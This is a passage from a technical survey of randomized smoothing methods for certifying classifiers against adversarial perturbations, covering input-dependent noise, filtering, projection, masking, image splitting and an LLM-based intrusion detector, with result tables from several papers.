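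They also built a rule that stays within the limit. It raises σ for pictures far from their 20 nearest training pictures, but changes it by only about 1% or 2% per unit of Euclidean distance. The certificate then assumes the most harmful noise level possible at each distance under this rate. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method did better than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because it certified some radii beyond the sampling ceiling. It was generally worse at σ = 0.5. Ordinary accuracy did not change significantly, and numerical problems prevented the method from being used on ImageNet.

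Some methods ignore the problem, including the per-picture noise tuning in *UniCR* that produced the l-infinity gain on ImageNet reported earlier. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* that tuning per picture is not sound, although tuning the noise during training and then fixing it is sound.

### Keeping the level constant nearby

The proof still works if σ is constant throughout the certified region, even if it varies elsewhere. A classifier can ensure this by storing every picture with its noise level, then reusing that level for any new picture that falls inside the stored picture's certified region. ANCER does this, following an earlier method by Alfarra and colleagues.

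The repair needs more storage and running time as the system sees more pictures, and the certificates can depend on the order in which pictures arrive. Eiras and colleagues had the system abstain whenever two certified regions overlapped, which rarely happened among their test pictures. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) object that the memory makes it unclear which classifier the certificate describes, since each input changes the classifier. They add that the certificates are mathematically invalid without the memory.

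Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the memory by smoothing the choice of noise level as well:

1. A first network looks at noisy copies of the picture and votes for one of a few levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. The noise for this vote has a fixed level at least as large as the largest option.
2. The usual theorem gives a radius R_σ within which this choice cannot change.
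3. A second network classifies the picture under noise of the chosen level, which gives the usual radius R_c.
4. The certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Within R_σ every altered picture gets the same noise level, so the method works like ordinary smoothing and Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies. The noise level may jump by a factor of two or more outside R_σ, which is why the limits of Súkeník and colleagues do not rule out the method. Each vote is allowed half the error probability, so the total stays at 0.1%. Sun and colleagues also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

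They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoising and 10,000 noisy copies. Certified accuracy was:

| Noise | l2 radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Chosen per picture, same classifier | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 3.5% |
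| Chosen per picture, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

The adaptive method gives one classifier that does reasonably well at all radii, which no fixed noise level achieves. It also beats the previous best input-dependent method at most radii, for instance by 45.3% to 39.2% at radius 0.5. It takes about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing.

At each radius in the table, however, one of the fixed levels beats the adaptive method with the same classifier. Fine-tuning reverses this only at radius 2.0, and the fixed-level classifiers were not fine-tuned. On ImageNet, the better of two fixed levels beats even the fine-tuned version at every reported radius, for example by 52.4% to 48.0% at radius 1.0. A defender who has to meet a single l-infinity budget needs only one l2 radius, so these results favour a fixed σ in that case.

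Sun and colleagues report only l2 radii, and converting these to l-infinity still divides them by √d. Their method can also choose between networks trained for different noise levels, which could improve p_A but would not change the conversion.

### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Filtering the noisy copies before the vote also makes the noise depend on the input, though less obviously. The remaining copies follow a Gaussian restricted to the region the filter keeps. When the input moves and this region stays fixed, the restricted distribution changes shape.

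The September 2026 counterexample described earlier, in which the usual formula overstated the radius almost twofold, can be modified to make the overstatement arbitrarily large. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and a filter keeps only copies below −5, which belong to one class, and copies above 5, which belong to another. At the input −0.21, the first class gets about 90% of the surviving votes. The usual formula then gives a radius of 1.28, but the prediction changes at 0, only 0.21 away. If the cut-offs are moved farther from 0, the input with a 90% share lies even closer to that boundary. Khilji and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the filter, the shares of the surviving votes cannot guarantee any positive radius.

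Their simplest repair does not change the predictions. It counts each class's votes as a share of all copies drawn, including the discarded ones. This repair gave the exact radius in the earlier counterexample.

The other repair needs a bound on how widely the surviving copies spread, valid at every input the certificate has to cover. It then uses a Rényi divergence bound on the surviving votes. In an example with σ = 1, the filter keeps two horizontal bands, at heights from −1 to −0.9 and from 0.9 to 1, with one class in each. For an input at height −0.1, the four radii are:

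| Method | Radius |
|---|---|
| Counting all copies drawn | 0.041 |
| Bounding the spread | 0.095 |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.1 |
| Usual formula on the surviving votes | 0.119 |

On CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set modelled on CIFAR-10, bounding the spread certified more pictures than counting all copies, using the same filtered network and no extra runs. Khilji and colleagues also examined a filter from AuditVotes, a published system that discards low-confidence votes, and found label changes inside the radii the usual formula gave. A valid certificate of this kind is still an l2 certificate, so filtering does not remove the √d factor.

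### Projecting the picture first

Pfrommer and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions before adding noise. They use principal component analysis to describe each picture by its coordinates along the k directions in which the training pictures vary most. They add Gaussian noise to these k coordinates, rebuild a picture from the result and classify it.

The usual theorem gives a radius R in the k-dimensional space. An attack cannot change the prediction if its projection onto the kept directions is shorter than R, however large it is in the discarded directions. The certified region is therefore a cylinder, round in the kept directions and unbounded in the discarded ones. However, the classifier cannot use any information in the discarded directions.

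On CIFAR-10 they kept 450 of 3,072 directions, which cost two percentage points of accuracy, 85.8% instead of 87.8%. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, 150 directions were enough for 91.4%, compared with 92.6% for ordinary smoothing. They measured the certified volume within the set of valid pictures:

| Median certified volume | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 10^(−4377) | 10^(−4280) |
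| ANCER without memory | 10^(−3881) | 10^(−4031) |
| Projected smoothing | 10^(−3175) | 10^(−1578) |

The ANCER figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if each picture's noise applied everywhere. On CIFAR-10, projected smoothing certifies a volume 10^1202 times larger than ordinary smoothing does. In 3,072 dimensions, an l2 ball would gain as much volume if its radius were 2.5 times larger. However, the radii in the projected space were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, and the extra volume lies in the discarded directions.

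That volume covers real attacks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected network using only directions that together account for 1% of the variation in CIFAR-10. Their attack succeeded about as often as an unrestricted one, with l-infinity changes about four times as large. A person could still easily recognise the altered pictures.

The l-infinity protection that projection adds depends on which directions it keeps. An attack that changes every value by r has length r√d. Averaged over all sign patterns, the squared length of its projection onto k directions is r²k, so at least one pattern keeps a length of r√k or more. The largest projected length is therefore between r√k and r√d. With 450 directions, the l-infinity radius could be at most 2.6 times R/√d.

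Principal components of photographs are a poor choice for reaching that limit. Photographs vary most in broad patterns of light and dark, so the directions kept capture almost all of the overall brightness. Brightening every pixel by r therefore still moves the projection by nearly r√d. Shrinking a picture by averaging blocks of pixels has the same problem, because the attacker can still raise every block's average by r. Principal component analysis, which Blum and colleagues suggested as a possible way around their theorem, mostly removes attacks with fine patterns and leaves those with broad ones.

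Keeping k individual pixel values would reach the lower end of the range, because an attack could then move the projection by at most r√k. But it is hard to know which pixels matter, and they differ between pictures.

### Masking the parts that do not matter

Lyu and colleagues let the classifier choose the pixels for each picture and include this choice in the guarantee. Their method looks at the picture twice:

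1. It adds Gaussian noise of level σ₁ to the whole picture. From this noisy copy, a network predicts a mask w, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
2. It multiplies the original picture by the mask and adds fresh noise of level σ₂ · ‖w‖₂/√d.
3. It averages the two noisy versions, giving more weight to the less noisy one at each pixel, and classifies the result.

The smoothed classifier repeats all three steps many times and takes the majority vote.

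An l-infinity attack of size r can move the whole picture by r√d, which is r√d/σ₁ standard deviations of the first noise. It can move the masked picture by at most r · ‖w‖₂. The second noise shrinks with the mask in the same proportion, so this is at most r√d/σ₂ standard deviations, whatever the mask. Results on differential privacy show that the two shifts combine as the root of the sum of their squares, even though the second look depends on the first. The prediction is safe while the total is below Φ⁻¹(p_A), which gives

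r = Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √( d · (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) )

The factor √d has not gone away. If both σ₁ and σ₂ are √2 · σ, as in the experiments, the formula is the same as for ordinary smoothing with noise level σ. The benefit is that the classifier sees the important pixels more clearly at the same radius. When the mask keeps a share q of the pixels fully and deletes the others, the noise left on the kept pixels is σ · √(2q/(1 + q)):

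| Share of pixels kept | 100% | 50% | 25% | 11% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the kept pixels, relative to σ | 1 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

If an object covers a fixed number of pixels in a growing picture, σ has to grow as √d to hold the l-infinity radius, but the noise on the object can stay about the same. The first look still needs noise that grows as √d, so finding the object becomes harder. The steady noise on the object does not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem requires that a difference in any single pixel remain detectable, and masking drops that requirement for the background.

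The advantage is specific to l-infinity. An l2 attacker can confine the whole perturbation to the kept pixels, in which case the mask does not reduce the perturbation's l2 norm.

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea by placing CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs. With σ = 1.0, ordinary accuracy was:

| Side of the whole picture in pixels | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 |
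|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 48.0% | 42.5% | 41.3% | 33.8% |
| Best other method | 47.3% | 45.1% | 42.2% | 41.3% |
| Two looks with a mask | 49.3% | 47.6% | 50.4% | 56.3% |

Accuracy with the mask rises even though the background adds no information. At the same σ and p_A, however, the l-infinity radius at 96 pixels is a third of the radius at 32 pixels. The method by Súkeník and colleagues, which adapts only the noise level, fell to 10.4% at 96 pixels.

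A more natural test used 160-by-160-pixel photographs of faces, and the network had to tell whether the mouth was slightly open. At an l-infinity radius of 0.004, or about one intensity level, certified accuracy rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. At about two levels, with more noise, it rose from 21.3% to 49.3%. A fixed mask did not help, because the mouth appeared in different places.

On unmodified ImageNet pictures, the gains were small. At a radius of about 1.3 intensity levels, certified accuracy rose from 21.7% to 23.1%. Either the classifier relies on most of an ImageNet picture, or the mask network could not find the parts it relies on. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 26 seconds instead of 12.

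### Splitting the picture in two

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name as Sun and colleagues for an unrelated method. The method splits an image into two smaller ones by taking alternate pixels from each 2-by-2 block. The smaller images have m and n values, where m + n = d. A separate network classifies noisy copies of each smaller image, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest sum of the two probabilities.

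Call the top-class probabilities p₁ and p₂. To change the result, an attacker has to move the two small pictures by distances that add up to at least σ · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The cheapest way in l2 is to divide this distance equally, and the certified radius is therefore

R = (σ/√2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

If both networks reach the p_A that a single network would reach on the full picture, R is √2, or about 1.41, times the usual radius. But each network sees only half the pixels. If the full picture lies at distance D from a flat boundary that depends equally on both halves, each half is only D/√2 from its own boundary, and the formula gives a radius of D again. Splitting increases the radius only if the networks lose less from the missing pixels than in this example, which is plausible when neighbouring pixels are nearly the same. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements in accuracy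 and l2 certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Their theoretical argument starts from Wu and colleagues' upper limit on the l2 radius, 5ρ/√d, where ρ is the length within which nearly all the noise lies. For the split picture, the corresponding limit is

5ρ₁/√(2m) + 5ρ₂/√(2n)

Xia and colleagues describe the limit for the split picture as shrinking at the slower rate of 1/√m + 1/√n. When the two halves are equal, this sum is 2√2/√d, which differs from 1/√d only by a constant. With the same noise in each value, the limit is about 5σ for the whole picture and 7σ for the split one, in any dimension.

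An l-infinity attack of size r can move the halves by r√m and r√n in l2 distance. With equal halves, the certified l-infinity radius is R/√d, the same as converting the l2 radius directly. The attacker can still change all d values, and the networks can no longer use patterns that depend on comparing pixels in different halves.

### When the attacker controls only a few values

Guarantees against l-infinity attacks shrink much less if the attacker cannot change most of the input. For example, a network intrusion detector classifies connections by features such as packet sizes, flags and response times, and a remote attacker can set only some of these directly. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, adds noise only to the features the attacker can set directly, which number 14 in one dataset, 25 in another and 27 in a third.

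An l-infinity change of 0.05 to all of these features has an l2 length of only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 2.8 for the same change to a CIFAR-10 image and 19 for an ImageNet image. Noise of level 0.25 and 200 noisy copies are therefore enough, since together they can certify an l2 radius of up to 0.46. The number of copies matters because each one requires a run of a language model with 8 billion parameters.

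At the l2 radius that covers this l-infinity budget, two language models reached these certified accuracies:

| Dataset | Controllable features | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 3.0% | 3.6% |

Each figure comes from 120 to 168 test connections. The failure on RT-IoT2022 shows that having few dimensions is not enough. With standard training, both models gave unstable answers on noisy inputs from this dataset, so p_A was too low. Training with more noisy copies improved the results considerably. Without any noise in training, the models also did badly on the other two datasets.

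The choice of which features get noise affects what the certificate covers more than its size. When Li put the noise on an equal number of randomly chosen features, certified accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points on average. But only noise on the controllable features gives a guarantee against an attacker who can change them. That guarantee does not cover features that the attacker influences indirectly, such as average timings over a whole connection, and it fails if the attacker gains control of a feature that Li treats as fixed.

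The limiting case is an attacker with a single parameter, such as the angle by which a picture is rotated. Fischer, Baader and Vechev published a method for certifying image transformations by smoothing in 2020. In the simplest version, the classifier rotates the picture by many random angles and takes a vote. If the angles have a standard deviation of σ degrees, and two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the sum of their angles, the vote cannot change for any rotation below

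σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) degrees

With σ = 10 and p_A = 0.99, this is 23 degrees for a picture of any size. In one dimension, all l_p norms are the same and √d is 1. Real pictures need a correction because each rotation interpolates between pixels and cuts off corners, so two rotations do not combine exactly. A 23-degree rotation changes the pixels far more than any perturbation in the l-infinity tables above, but the certificate does not cover an attacker who edits the pixels directly.
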